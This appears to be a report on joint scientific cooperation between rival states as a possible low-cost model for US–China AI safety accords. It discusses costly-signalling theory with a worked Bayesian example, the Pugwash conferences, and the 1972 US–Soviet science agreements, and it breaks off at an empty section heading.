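# Joint scientific cooperation between rival states as a low-cost AI accord

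## What a scientific accord between rivals is meant to achieve

Rival governments that could agree on little else have often agreed to do science together. American and Soviet scientists worked on joint projects during the Cold War, and the United States and China signed their first science agreement in 1979. Deals of this kind ask less of a government than an arms treaty does, and they have lately drawn interest as a model for artificial intelligence (AI), a technology in which the United States and China are the two leading powers. Many experts want rival countries to work together on making AI systems safe. Others suspect that such work would endanger national security, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

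Much of the evidence on what scientific accords between rival states achieve comes from older agreements, and people disagree about what it shows. Supporters conclude that joint research builds trust between governments, critics that it gives the other side useful know-how, and sceptics that it is mainly symbolic.

### Accords, umbrella agreements and joint work

A scientific accord is an agreement between governments to do or support research together, usually without limits on what either side may build. Nicolas Rüffin, a science policy researcher, gathered 1,138 such agreements between pairs of countries, dating from 1937 to 2020, in a dataset called *B-STA-R*. The usual form is an umbrella agreement, which sets general rules on matters such as property rights, visas and data. Government agencies then sign their own project agreements under it.

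The science and technology agreement between the United States and China does not itself mandate any activity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), a briefing for members of the US Congress, a joint commission of senior officials plans the work, and agencies have added about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements in fields from agriculture to nuclear safety. An observer can therefore infer almost nothing from the signing alone about how much scientific cooperation will follow.

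A scientific accord can lead to coordination or collaboration. In coordination, the parties state shared aims and pursue them separately. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed common goals without undertaking any joint effort to reach them. In collaboration, the parties carry out a task together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they ran a joint testing exercise. Both the hope of trust and the danger of leaks come mostly from collaboration, because a joint test requires people, equipment and some view of how the other side works, while a shared statement exposes almost nothing.

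Neither form requires goodwill. Bucknall and colleagues list several self-interested reasons for rivals to cooperate on sensitive technology: a risk may cross borders, uncertainty may lead to an escalation that nobody wants, or a project may cost more than one country can pay. A leading country may even share technology with its rival because the leader itself is safer when both have it. *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption*, a report from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, describes science diplomacy as a tool that nations or organisations use to pursue their own diplomatic objectives, which does not always serve the global good.

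### What makes an accord low-cost

An accord can be "low-cost" in three senses. It may require little money beyond travel, meetings and some laboratory time. It may barely restrict what either side can do, because neither gives up a weapon, a product or a line of research. And it may reveal few secrets, because the parties choose basic research, or topics on which each already knows what the other could tell it.

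A scientific accord can require little money, leave both countries free to act as they like afterwards, and reveal few secrets, but it need not do all three. A joint space flight can be expensive yet limit nothing that either country does later, while a visit to a weapons laboratory costs an air fare but may reveal a lot. One Cold War transfer met all three conditions. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. Bucknall and colleagues write that early versions were simple enough for the Americans to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information.

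### What would count as evidence

The claim that these accords build trust is the hardest to test, because people who took part in a friendly project tend to remember it fondly. Better evidence would be a change in what a government did, such as accepting an inspection or opening a negotiation, with officials citing the joint work as a reason in their papers at the time. Timing also matters, since an accord cannot have started an improvement that was already under way. A project that continued through a serious quarrel between the two governments is stronger evidence than expressions of goodwill at the signing.

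Counts of visitors, students or joint papers are not enough to show leakage, because an accord is meant to create contact. Showing leakage requires tracing a particular piece of know-how from the joint work into a weapon, a product or a patent. The Congressional Research Service cites some evidence of this kind in the Chinese case, namely patents that US officials tied to joint projects. It also cites much weaker evidence, that the agreement gave Chinese students a framework for studying in the United States. Even when a transfer has been traced, judging its effect requires asking whether knowledge also came back and how soon the rival would have developed the know-how alone. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, accepts that Chinese researchers are likely to discover most of the same technical secrets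 eventually, but argues that a lead of a few months in AI could still be worth protecting.

Whether an agreement is merely symbolic is easier to check, because auditors can count the activities it leads to. When the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, examined two of the early US–Soviet agreements, it found that the activity was mainly meetings to negotiate frameworks for cooperation. A later GAO review found much more research. Seven federal agencies took part in 575 international science agreements in fiscal year 1997, and more than 90% of these led to research projects or related activity, according to a summary by SSTI, an American non-profit that follows research policy.

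That second figure covers agreements with 57 countries, including friendly ones, and a consultation among scientists was enough to qualify as activity. Still, it makes it hard to argue that science agreements are generally empty. The sceptic's better argument is that an accord can produce plenty of good science and remain symbolic as diplomacy if it changes nothing outside science.

### Why a cheap signature reveals little

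The standard explanation of how an accord could build trust is that signing it is a costly signal, an act that a party with bad intentions would be unlikely to take and that therefore gives the other side evidence about the signer's intentions. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied when such signals succeed. His central result, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

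Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out the simplest form of the model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Two states each choose to cooperate or to defect, which means taking advantage of the other or at least guarding against it. A trustworthy state values mutual cooperation at 2, cheating a cooperating partner at 1, mutual defection at 0 and being cheated at −1. An exploitative state values cheating at 2 and mutual cooperation at 1, and its other two values are the same. Each state knows its own type but can only guess at the other's. Trust is the probability *t* that a state assigns to its rival being trustworthy.

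Those numbers determine how much trust a one-off act of cooperation requires. If a trustworthy state expects a trustworthy rival to cooperate and an exploitative one to defect, its expected payoff is 2*t* − (1 − *t*), or 3*t* − 1, from cooperating and *t* from defecting. Cooperation is the better choice only when *t* is above one half. Two trustworthy states that each put *t* at 0.3 will therefore both defect, and each will take the other's defection as confirmation of its distrust. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

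Kydd's solution is to let the states interact twice, with different stakes in the first round. If the first-round stakes are very low, an exploitative state may cooperate too, since it gives up little and may lull its rival into taking a bigger risk later. If they are very high, even a trustworthy state will not risk cooperating first. Between these extremes is a range where trustworthy states cooperate and exploitative ones do not, because only the exploitative state gives up something it wants by behaving well. Kydd showed that such a range exists however low trust is at the start, and that less trust calls for smaller opening stakes. This gives some support to starting with a modest accord, provided that the stakes are high enough to keep an exploitative state from signing.

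A worked example shows how much hangs on that proviso. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real pair of governments. Let a government believe at the outset that its rival is trustworthy with probability 0.30, and let a trustworthy rival sign a proposed accord with probability 0.95. The accord is cheap, so an exploitative rival would sign it too, with probability 0.85. The rival signs. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the government's new belief:

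(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.285 / 0.880 ≈ 0.32

Belief has risen from 0.30 to 0.32, which is next to nothing. Now let the accord contain something that an exploitative rival would hate to give, so that it signs with probability 0.20:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.285 / 0.425 ≈ 0.67

The same signature now raises the government's trust in the rival above the threshold of one half, so in Kydd's game its best move changes from defecting to cooperating. The table also shows two more cases and what the government should believe if the rival refuses to sign.

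| Chance that an exploitative rival signs | Belief after the rival signs | Belief after the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The easier an accord is for an exploitative rival to sign, the less its signature reveals. In this example, raising the belief that the rival is not exploitative to one half requires an accord that an exploitative rival would sign no more than about 41% of the time. Eight accords that it would each sign 85% of the time would also be enough if each signature were independent evidence, but they are a poor substitute because a government that signs one accord for publicity will sign the next for the same reason.

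In the second row of the right-hand column, a refusal to sign lowers belief from 0.30 to 0.13, a much larger change than a signature produces, because refusal is rare when nearly everyone would sign. By the same reasoning, a rival's withdrawal from an accord that is easy to join may be more informative than years of membership, unless its government leaves for some other reason, such as pressure at home.

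Spending heavily on a joint project is usually a poor signal of trustworthiness, because the expense deters an exploitative government no more than a trustworthy one. A better signal is to accept an exposure or restraint that only an exploitative government would mind, such as letting foreign inspectors see a site where it had planned to cheat. A low-cost accord leaves out such requirements.

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people reason as the model predicts in a laboratory experiment at Purdue University. The 321 subjects, nearly all of them undergraduates, played for up to a dollar in the second round. The experimenters told each player the chance that their partner was trustworthy (one third, one half or two thirds) and varied the first round's stakes from one fifth to twice those of the second. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals came from trustworthy players.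 Since about half of all players were trustworthy, cooperating at those stakes revealed little about a player. At the highest stakes, the share was nearly 85%. Subjects also revised their beliefs more when cooperation had cost more, as the model predicts.

But the players were much warier than the model predicts. When initial trust was low, pairs of trustworthy players still failed to reach mutual cooperation 60% to 80% of the time, even at moderate stakes, where signals should work best. Students playing for small sums are very different from foreign ministries. But Yoder and Haynes deliberately designed the experiment to favour cooperation, so this failure is stronger evidence than a success would have been. Low initial trust seems to be an obstacle in itself, and it is normal between rivals.

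### What a cheap accord might do anyway

Defenders of accords that require little of either side can accept all of this and reply that signalling was never the main purpose, and that the other benefits don't depend on whether the governments signed sincerely. Joint work shows each side which of the other's institutes are good, what their researchers worry about, and who influences the leadership. It also creates personal contacts, so that in an emergency an official knows whom to call. And it leaves in place visa procedures, data rules and a commission that meets, all of which the two governments can use if they later want a harder agreement.

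RAND makes this case for talks between American and Chinese AI experts, citing permissive action links as a precedent. It argues that a history of contact between specialists helped the United States share the technology with the Soviet Union, and that the lack of such a history hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only three countries, which differed in other ways. RAND also reports that American policymakers held back from Pakistan partly because they feared that better control over its weapons would encourage it to keep them at higher readiness, so the lack of contact was at most part of the explanation.

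Scientific cooperation can also keep states in contact when they have no diplomatic relations. The United States and Iran have had none since 1980, yet their academies of science reached an agreement in the early 2000s and held around 20 joint research seminars over the following decade. In *Science diplomacy. On several basic notions and key questions*, an introduction to the subject, the economist Pierre-Bruno Ruffini gives this as an example of science standing in for diplomacy. The case shows that contact can last without official relations but may not restore them, even after a decade. Ruffini warns that national interests generally predominate in such cooperation, whatever the participants feel about the universal values of science. He notes that even exchanges between American and Soviet researchers could continue only because both governments issued the visas.

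### Which came first, the thaw or the accord

If governments control visas, better political relations may lead to scientific accords rather than result from them. The main objection from the study of science diplomacy is that relations improve for other reasons, and governments looking for something agreeable to sign choose science because it is readily available. The dates of past agreements lend this objection support. Rüffin, in an essay presenting *B-STA-R*, reports that the number of agreements between 1950 and 1990 roughly followed the phases of the Cold War. Western and Eastern bloc countries signed more of them during the détente of the 1970s, when West Germany was pursuing its policy of opening to the East. China signed its early agreements with communist allies, then turned to Western countries after it had split with Moscow and relations with the West had thawed. South Africa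 signed many agreements in a surge after apartheid ended.

Rüffin offers these patterns as a first look at the data. A count of signatures also cannot show what an accord did once it was in force, and he leaves open whether agreements lead to more contact between researchers at all. In an earlier study, *Science and Technology Agreements in the Toolbox of Science Diplomacy*, Rüffin and Schreiterer (2017) mapped the agreements of six countries and the European Union from 1961 to 2016 and interviewed practitioners. Many practitioners regard such agreements as highly effective. The four negotiations they examined pointed to limited strategic use, and they found that an agreement could mean different things to different people in the same negotiation.

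Politics can also reduce joint science while an accord is in force. *Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union (28) and the United States of America* (2022) finds that the number of papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers began to fall in 2019, before the pandemic, and fell more noticeably than the number written with European partners. The study attributes this partly to political pressure from both sides, at a time when the FBI was opening more cases on improper transfers of technology to China. The two governments had renewed their umbrella agreement in 2018. The agreement did not prevent the fall, though one cannot tell from these figures whether the fall would have been steeper without it.

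*Science diplomacy and the improvement of the world order*, a paper for a July 2026 conference of historians of science in Edinburgh, gives the most direct verdict so far. It draws on existing literature on several cases of scientific cooperation between hostile countries, from Soviet–American trials of polio vaccine to volcano research with North Korea. It provisionally finds that international politics influences scientific cooperation much more than scientific cooperation influences politics. It adds that an open channel between opponents has some diplomatic use, and that science is one such channel.

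"Much more" leaves room for some influence in the other direction, and an accord that follows a thaw may still help prolong it. The laboratory results suggest why the two directions are hard to separate. If cooperation comes more easily where trust already exists, governments will sign most of their accords when they least need reassurance. Contacts that began in bad times are therefore better evidence of whether joint science can improve relations than agreements from a friendly summit.

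Five facts about a past accord are most useful for judging which of the claims it supports. The first is whether the two sides exchanged courtesies, published results, or access to something that one of them would rather have hidden. The second is who controlled the exchange. Scientists who choose their own topics may reach subjects that officials would avoid, while a government that picks the delegates can steer them towards secrets or away from them. The third is what leaked, and whether it mattered to a weapon or an industry. The fourth is whether the work survived a crisis between the governments, or whether one of them cancelled it as an easy way to show displeasure. The fifth is whether a binding commitment followed, and whether its negotiators used the people, data or methods that the joint work had produced. If they didn't, the commitment could be due entirely to better relations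 between the governments.

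## The Pugwash conferences of scientists

The earliest of these contacts began without any agreement between governments. On 9 July 1955, in London, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out what is now known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which called for an end to the nuclear arms race and urged scientists to "assemble in conference". Albert Einstein was among its eleven signatories. Two years later, twenty-two scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, for the first of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. The conferences became the best-known example of unofficial dialogue between rivals, and organisers of today's AI dialogues have taken them as a model.

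### Who came and who paid

No Soviet scientist signed the manifesto. Russell had sent a draft to the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who replied cautiously but positively, with the approval of the Communist Party leadership. Fabian Lüscher (2020), in *Party, Peers, Publicity*, reconstructed these dealings from Soviet archives. Organisers first planned to meet in India in January 1957, but dropped the plan because of the Suez crisis. They then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, to host the scientists at his estate in Pugwash. The first conference took place less than a year after Suez and the Hungarian uprising, when East–West relations were bad, although Stalin's death in 1953 had made such contacts easier.

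Eaton paid for three conferences in Canada and much of a fourth in Austria, according to *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020). He was a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and liked publicity, which made his money awkward for the Americans. In the autumn of 1960, during the presidential election campaign, leading American participants distanced themselves from him in a public letter. Later, each national group sent a yearly contribution.

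The conferences grew quickly. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), the introduction to a volume of archive-based histories, reports that some 430 scientists had attended at least one by 1967. A small Continuing Committee, dominated at first by American, British and Soviet scientists, chose whom to invite. Participants circulated papers in advance and argued over them for three to five days. They could repeat what they had heard but not say who had said it, a policy the organisers called "private, but not secret". The organisers also set aside small rooms for unplanned talks and arranged picnics and concerts where people could speak more freely.

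The Soviet delegates were at most partly independent, although Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the organisation until 1973, said that participants represented only themselves. The party leadership approved all four members of the 1957 delegation, and one of them, officially a translator, was monitoring the meeting for the KGB. Before the second conference, in 1958, the delegates received twelve pages of directives to press for a ban on nuclear tests and to remind the meeting of Sputnik, the satellite whose launch had shown what Soviet rockets could do.

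Western governments were suspicious for much the same reason. British officials at first saw the conferences as communist fronts. In 1959 the government asked John Cockcroft, a senior figure in its atomic energy programme, to assemble a scientifically strong and politically reliable team for the next meeting in Moscow. By 1962, Sachse writes, the Foreign Office was backing the conferences and trying to influence who went and what they said. Two Americans who attended the Moscow conference in late 1960, Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow, went on to advise President Kennedy.

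### The black boxes

The test-ban talks of the early 1960s stalled over a measurement problem. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and scientists could not always tell the two apart using distant instruments. The United States and Britain therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government would accept few visits or none.

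At a Pugwash conference in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a way to narrow the gap. Each side would allow sealed automatic seismic stations, soon known as black boxes, in the parts of its territory where earthquakes were common. A station near a tremor gets a clearer record than one on another continent, and the seal would guard against tampering by the host. Outsiders would have some control over the equipment and the data without living at the site. Each time the records showed that a tremor was an earthquake, there would be one less reason to send inspectors.

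On 22 November 1962 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that the idea had limitations but deserved careful consideration, and he named the six scientists' conference as its source, according to Hansard (1962), the official record of debates. Four weeks later, Hansard shows, a member asked about a Soviet proposal for three black boxes inside the Soviet Union, open to international personnel. The minister replied that such stations could help detect and identify tremors, but that some on-site inspection would still be necessary.

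An idea from a private meeting had become a Soviet negotiating position within the year, and the parliamentary record leaves little doubt about how it got there. It is less clear who was persuading whom. If Moscow was still instructing its delegates as closely as it had in 1958, the three Soviet scientists may have been testing an idea that their government already liked. In that case, the conference would have conveyed a change in Soviet policy without causing it. That would still have been useful, because a government can disown a scientist's suggestion more easily than a diplomat's.

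The black boxes did not settle the dispute. The Federation of American Scientists reported in March 1963 that the United States regarded them cautiously, as a supplement to inspections and its own detection systems. By then Moscow had offered three inspections a year and Washington had lowered its demand from at least ten to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. The talks stalled there. The treaty that the two governments and Britain signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which could be detected without inspectors. It still allowed underground tests, which the black boxes were meant to detect. American seismologists did not monitor a test site from Soviet soil until the 1980s.

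Pugwash may have helped the treaty more generally. Sachse credits the conferences with keeping Kennedy's advisers, such as Wiesner, in contact with Soviet counterparts, such as Evgenii Fedorov, through crises that kept threatening the talks. However, the governments had other reasons to sign. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had just brought them close to war, and Khrushchev wanted to move resources from the military to the civilian economy. They also had other unofficial channels. The American editor Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the months before the treaty. The historian Paul Rubinson, whose work Sachse cites, goes further and argues that scientists on both sides, at Pugwash and elsewhere, helped to preserve the logic of deterrence and so to make a complete test ban impossible.

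### The argument against missile defence

The second idea took much longer to spread and met resistance. In the early 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. Several American scientists had concluded that such defences would make both countries less safe.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and one builds a defence that can stop 200. Its rival can restore the balance by adding 200 warheads, probably for less than the defence cost, and both sides will have spent more without gaining anything. Defences also give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis. Suppose both sides have such defences, and a surprise attack could destroy 800 of the victim's warheads. The attacker's defence could then stop all 200 that remained. Without that defence, those 200 would have got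 through, and the threat of such retaliation would probably have deterred the attack.

The argument was unfamiliar to many Soviet scientists, whose military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, wrote the fullest account of how they came to accept it. Rani tested that account claim by claim in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a study of whether philanthropists should fund such talks.

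The best evidence concerns one person, the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, who seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American case against missile defences in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Two American scientists who met him before and after the change attributed it to informal meetings in between. These took place outside the main conferences but depended on acquaintances made there. When Pugwash began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss security together. In the 1980s a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, recalling that American physicists had helped to convince senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that missile defences would be futile and would stimulate an arms race. The federation's chairman at the time describes the letter in the Physics Today article *Gorbachev's unofficial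 arms-control advisers*.

At the 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on missile defence and a military official in the Soviet delegation spoke against them. Their disagreement caught the attention of political leaders in Moscow. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller Soviet–American study group that had grown out of Pugwash. Several of the scientists had personal or institutional connections to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to the few others who decided arms policy. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a missile base.

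The last link is the weakest, because there is very little direct evidence of what the scientists told the leaders or what the leaders made of it. Soviet officials did use the American argument in the negotiations, but they may just have been speaking in terms the other side would welcome. They could also have learned it from American officials, who were making the same case. Brezhnev also badly wanted an arms agreement of some kind.

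Rani concludes that two explanations are about equally likely. In one, Soviet leaders had already decided that missile defence would not work, so they gave up nothing by limiting it and would have signed anyway. In the other, which is Evangelista's view, they still had hopes for the technology, and the scientists' warnings were crucial in persuading them to accept limits. If the two are equally likely, the chance that Pugwash was decisive is at most about one half. As a reader pointed out in a comment on the study, this is hard to reconcile with Rani's claim that the case proves unofficial talks can have very large effects. Another commenter, who was writing a doctorate on arms control agreements, warned that Pugwash might have been chosen because it had gone well. Rani replied that the aim was to learn how much such talks can achieve at their best, which implies that most dialogues should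 be expected to achieve less.

### Whether expert communities change policy

Both examples illustrate a larger claim, that networks of experts can change what states want. Political scientists call such a network an epistemic community, a group of professionals with recognised expertise relevant to policy. Emanuel Adler applied the idea to arms control in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992). Nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on theories and models, which a community of American experts supplied. Washington adopted the experts' ideas, which then spread to Moscow and were reflected in the 1972 treaty. Adler described Pugwash as a kind of switchboard through which people made and kept connections.

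Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) uses Russian archives and interviews to examine the Soviet side. It concludes that foreign scientists and activists at times played a crucial role by bringing information and ideas into a closed society. Evangelista also responds to the charge that the Soviet delegates were mouthpieces, with an argument he calls the paradox of state strength. Outsiders find it hard to reach decision-makers in a centralised state, but an approved scientist may be able to speak to them directly. American scientists could speak freely, but officials could ignore them. The physicist Victor Weisskopf, who attended the conferences, also saw his Soviet counterparts' closeness to power as an advantage.

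Adler and Evangelista are often cited for the same conclusion, but their accounts differ in how much they depend on Pugwash. If, as Adler argues, Washington adopted the experts' ideas and then taught them to Soviet negotiators, the treaty could have come about without the conferences. Evangelista's account requires that Soviet scientists were convinced before the negotiations began and argued the case at home.

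The publisher of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* acknowledges that many observers think movements like Pugwash had a negligible influence. Physics Today's review of the book finds his argument powerful, but notes that institutions in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. The political scientist Bernd Kubbig (1998), who studied sources that nobody had systematically evaluated before, calls the scientists icebreakers but adds that the same sources also show the limits of the conferences.

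Evangelista can show that the meetings took place, that at least one important Soviet participant changed his mind, and that such people had access to the leadership. His critics can point to other motives that might have been enough on their own to explain the leaders' decisions. Neither side has a record showing that Soviet leaders decided something because of what a scientist told them, and such a record may never turn up. Evangelista worked in the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the party and the foreign ministry, as he recalls in a review for ISSF, a forum for historians of international security. But by 1994 he was already saying that they held less than one might hope, according to interview notes published by Russian Peace and Democracy. Pugwash participants also preferred to settle delicate business in person or by telephone, which left fewer written records. Kraft and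 Sachse suggest that historians should worry less about influence and treat the organisation's long life as a sign of its usefulness. That is weak evidence, since an organisation can also last because its members enjoy it and governments find it harmless.

### Trust, leaks and propaganda

There is a strong case that the conferences built trust among the scientists themselves. Rotblat and the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch became close to Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the early Soviet delegations, although all three knew that he reported to the party. The meetings also continued through serious quarrels. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, the scientists still met that month in Vermont, though Rotblat recalled that the news cast a deep shadow over the gathering. There is much less sign that this trust spread to the governments. Rani found no sign that the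 friendships made officials on either side more confident that the other would keep an agreement. Attending also demanded too little of the Soviet Union to reveal much about its intentions.

None of these histories traces a leak of weapons know-how from a Pugwash meeting to a Soviet programme. The risk was real, because the Soviet delegation included a KGB officer and, later, some Western participants advised their governments on nuclear policy. But participants mostly discussed strategy and verification, and the most important thing the Soviets got from the Americans was an argument the Americans were eager to share. The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because participants wrote down so little. Delegates could also have learned who mattered on the other side and what worried them, which is useful to an intelligence service but was also one of the purposes of meeting.

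The charge of symbolism fits the early years best. In August 1957, a month after the first conference, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, advised the party leadership to use the scientists' movement to reinforce its own disarmament demands. Within two weeks the party had collected 198 scientists' signatures for a statement supporting the latest Soviet proposal. In September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow to endorse a ban on nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union went on building and testing. The conferences later went beyond symbolism, as the black boxes and the missile-defence debate show, but the Soviet state never gave up control over who could take part. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote to the conferences in 1975 and 1982. The paper *Two Letters to the Pugwash* (2026)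 treats his letters as a critique, from inside the Soviet system, of both Soviet science diplomacy and Pugwash. The second letter was never delivered to the anniversary meeting he wrote it for, and reached the West only months later.

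## The 1972 US–Soviet agreements on science and the environment

Pugwash was a movement of scientists that governments watched and tried to steer. In May 1972 the American and Soviet governments agreed to cooperate on science themselves. At a summit in Moscow, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leaders signed agreements on the environment and medical research on 23 May. On 24 May they signed one agreement on science and technology and another on space, which included a joint docking flight. On 26 May they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim limit on offensive missiles. More science agreements followed, on subjects from farming to artificial hearts, and by 1974 there were eleven.

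The science and technology agreement lasted ten years, until the United States let it lapse. The environmental agreement survived the same disputes and was still in force when the Soviet Union broke up. The same governments signed both in the same week and ran them in much the same way, so comparing them is a fairly good way to find out why some accords last.

### What each side wanted

Nixon justified the agreements to Congress on 1 June 1972 by saying that habits of cooperation would give both countries a "steadily growing vested interest" in good relations. If enough ministries, laboratories and companies gained from joint work, leaders on both sides would lose something by starting a quarrel, even if they did not trust each other.

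Other motives were less public. *The Way to the Rubicon* (Yungblud, 2022) traces the American decision partly to worries about Europe. Finland had signed a scientific agreement with Moscow in 1955, and Italy, France and Britain had all done so by 1967. Soviet ambassadors had instructions to pursue European questions with practically no American involvement, and Washington risked being left out of the network its allies were building. In February 1969, four weeks after Nixon took office, the Soviet ambassador handed Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, a paper that proposed, among other things, wider scientific and technical ties. The National Security Council's staff then weighed the benefits of freer trade with communist countries against the danger of giving away advanced technology. By Yungblud's account, the benefits and dangers were about equal, and the deciding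 factor was Nixon's wish for a better climate in which to leave Vietnam and slow the nuclear arms race.

The administration also thought it was risking little. Two decades of export controls had not stopped the Soviet Union from reaching nuclear parity, and the United States could learn from Soviet work in metallurgy, automatic welding and nuclear fusion. Soviet leaders had promised since 1964 to modernise industry and raise living standards, and American technology could help with both. They also liked the prospect of signing as an equal partner of the leading scientific power.

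On this evidence, relations began to improve before the accords. American agencies began exploring joint projects only in 1970 and 1971, after the White House had decided to seek an arms deal. But people close to the summit took the scientific cooperation seriously. Anatoly Chernyaev, a Communist Party official, wrote in his diary that July that the two countries had crossed a great Rubicon of world history. Kissinger was less enthusiastic, and later wrote that détente was a way for rivals to deal with each other and did not presuppose friendship.

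### How the science agreement worked

Since the late 1950s, exchanges had mostly let individual scientists spend a month or more in a laboratory abroad. Under the new agreement, teams would solve problems together in subjects that neither side considered sensitive. The two governments wanted an overall balance of gains but would not insist on equal gains from every project.

A joint commission was to meet at least once a year, alternating between Washington and Moscow. Under it, joint working groups proposed projects, each with an American and a Soviet coordinator who dealt with each other directly. The first six groups covered energy, computers in management, agriculture, the production of substances by microbes, water resources and chemical catalysis. Together they proposed 54 topics. The commission chose 28 of these in March 1973 and added 16 new ones in November, in fields such as forestry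 and electrometallurgy. There were eventually eleven working groups, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research, took the leading role in managing them (Moore, 1987, *The US-USSR Agreement on Cooperation in the Fields of Science and Technology*).

The joint work had no dedicated funding. Agencies had to pay for travel, interpreters and equipment with money Congress had voted for other work, and six of the eleven project coordinators GAO interviewed thought this arrangement inadequate. The Soviet side was short of hard currency and wanted the host country to pay visitors' expenses, but some American agencies had no legal authority to do so. Translation cost about ten dollars a page, and one American group working on marine pollution could not judge the value of technical data it received from the Soviets because there was no money to translate it.

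The water resources group shows how slow these exchanges could be. On 21 May 1973 the US Bureau of Reclamation wrote to its Soviet counterpart to arrange an exchange of information. The Soviet reply was dated 15 August. The American embassy received it six days later, and the bureau got a translation on 30 September. Of the 132 days this took, the Soviets accounted for 86, but the Americans spent 40 getting the reply from their own embassy to the bureau. The Soviets now wanted to send 22 people in late October. The bureau postponed the visit because it thought the information should arrive before the visitors and because cold weather was coming.

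### A generator, a chemistry exchange and a glossary

The energy group's best-known project was on magnetohydrodynamics, a way of making electricity by driving very hot, electrically conducting gas through a magnetic field. Because the gas itself generates the current, the plant needs no turbine for that stage and can in principle get more power from the same amount of coal. Soviet engineers had a 25-megawatt pilot generator outside Moscow. The Americans had no comparable generator but could design and build better components.

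The two sides therefore had different things to contribute. The US Department of the Interior awarded a $171,000 contract to design a channel, the duct through which the gas flows, for testing in the Soviet machine. In return it expected performance data from a working plant and engineering data from Soviet studies. The department estimated the overall cost at $3 million, a large sum for these projects. The work later moved to the separate energy agreement of 1974. By 1980 the president's science adviser, Frank Press, could report that the Moscow experiments had provided valuable information for designing American facilities. The technology was disappointing, and neither country ever built a commercial plant. But the cooperation worked because each partner could see what it was getting.

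Joint work on catalysis, the study of substances that speed up chemical reactions, depended more on people than on machines. An early progress note in the CIA's files says that five American research fellows each spent at least three months in the Soviet Union, long enough to do some research. NSF gave universities about $250,000 for the programme in its first year. But one coordinator with a $50,000 grant could not find an American who knew the field, spoke Russian and was willing to take part. Almost half of each grant he and a colleague received paid for travel, living expenses and university overheads.

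The United States had more to lose in computing than in any other subject. The joint group on computing first met in Washington in October 1972, and its six Soviet members also visited a mathematics institute at New York University, an AT&T research centre, a large insurance company and a service centre run by the computer maker Control Data. The group chose five topics, including the management of large cities by computer and the theory of software design. A year later the Americans had still not appointed anyone to lead the projects.

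That delay was at least partly deliberate. NSF told GAO that it was tightly controlling the pace of the computing work to avoid a one-way transfer of technology. Where the United States was ahead, its scientists were to exchange theory but withhold hardware and software. Meeting records that the CIA later released show that, within these limits, the experts planned to exchange lecturers and agreed that they first needed a joint glossary, because they did not share a vocabulary for applying computers to economics. Both chairmen had to approve every plan. The two sides took two years to complete a work programme for one project, on training senior executives to use computers.

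This was a safe way to run an exchange in a sensitive field, but it was poorly suited to producing results. It also did little to slow the Soviet computer industry. Soviet engineers had decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and they showed their first versions in 1973, while the joint group was still discussing its topics.

Some of the disappointing projects failed for reasons other than caution. The American head of the microbiology group came home from Moscow in June 1973 doubting that the Soviets wanted a full exchange. They had turned down a request for a list of institutes, researchers and goals, saying the information was already available, and they showed no interest in sharing a new enzyme technique. He doubted his own side's commitment just as much. Four months later, the United States still had not named a chairman for any of the group's five projects.

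### What the evaluators found

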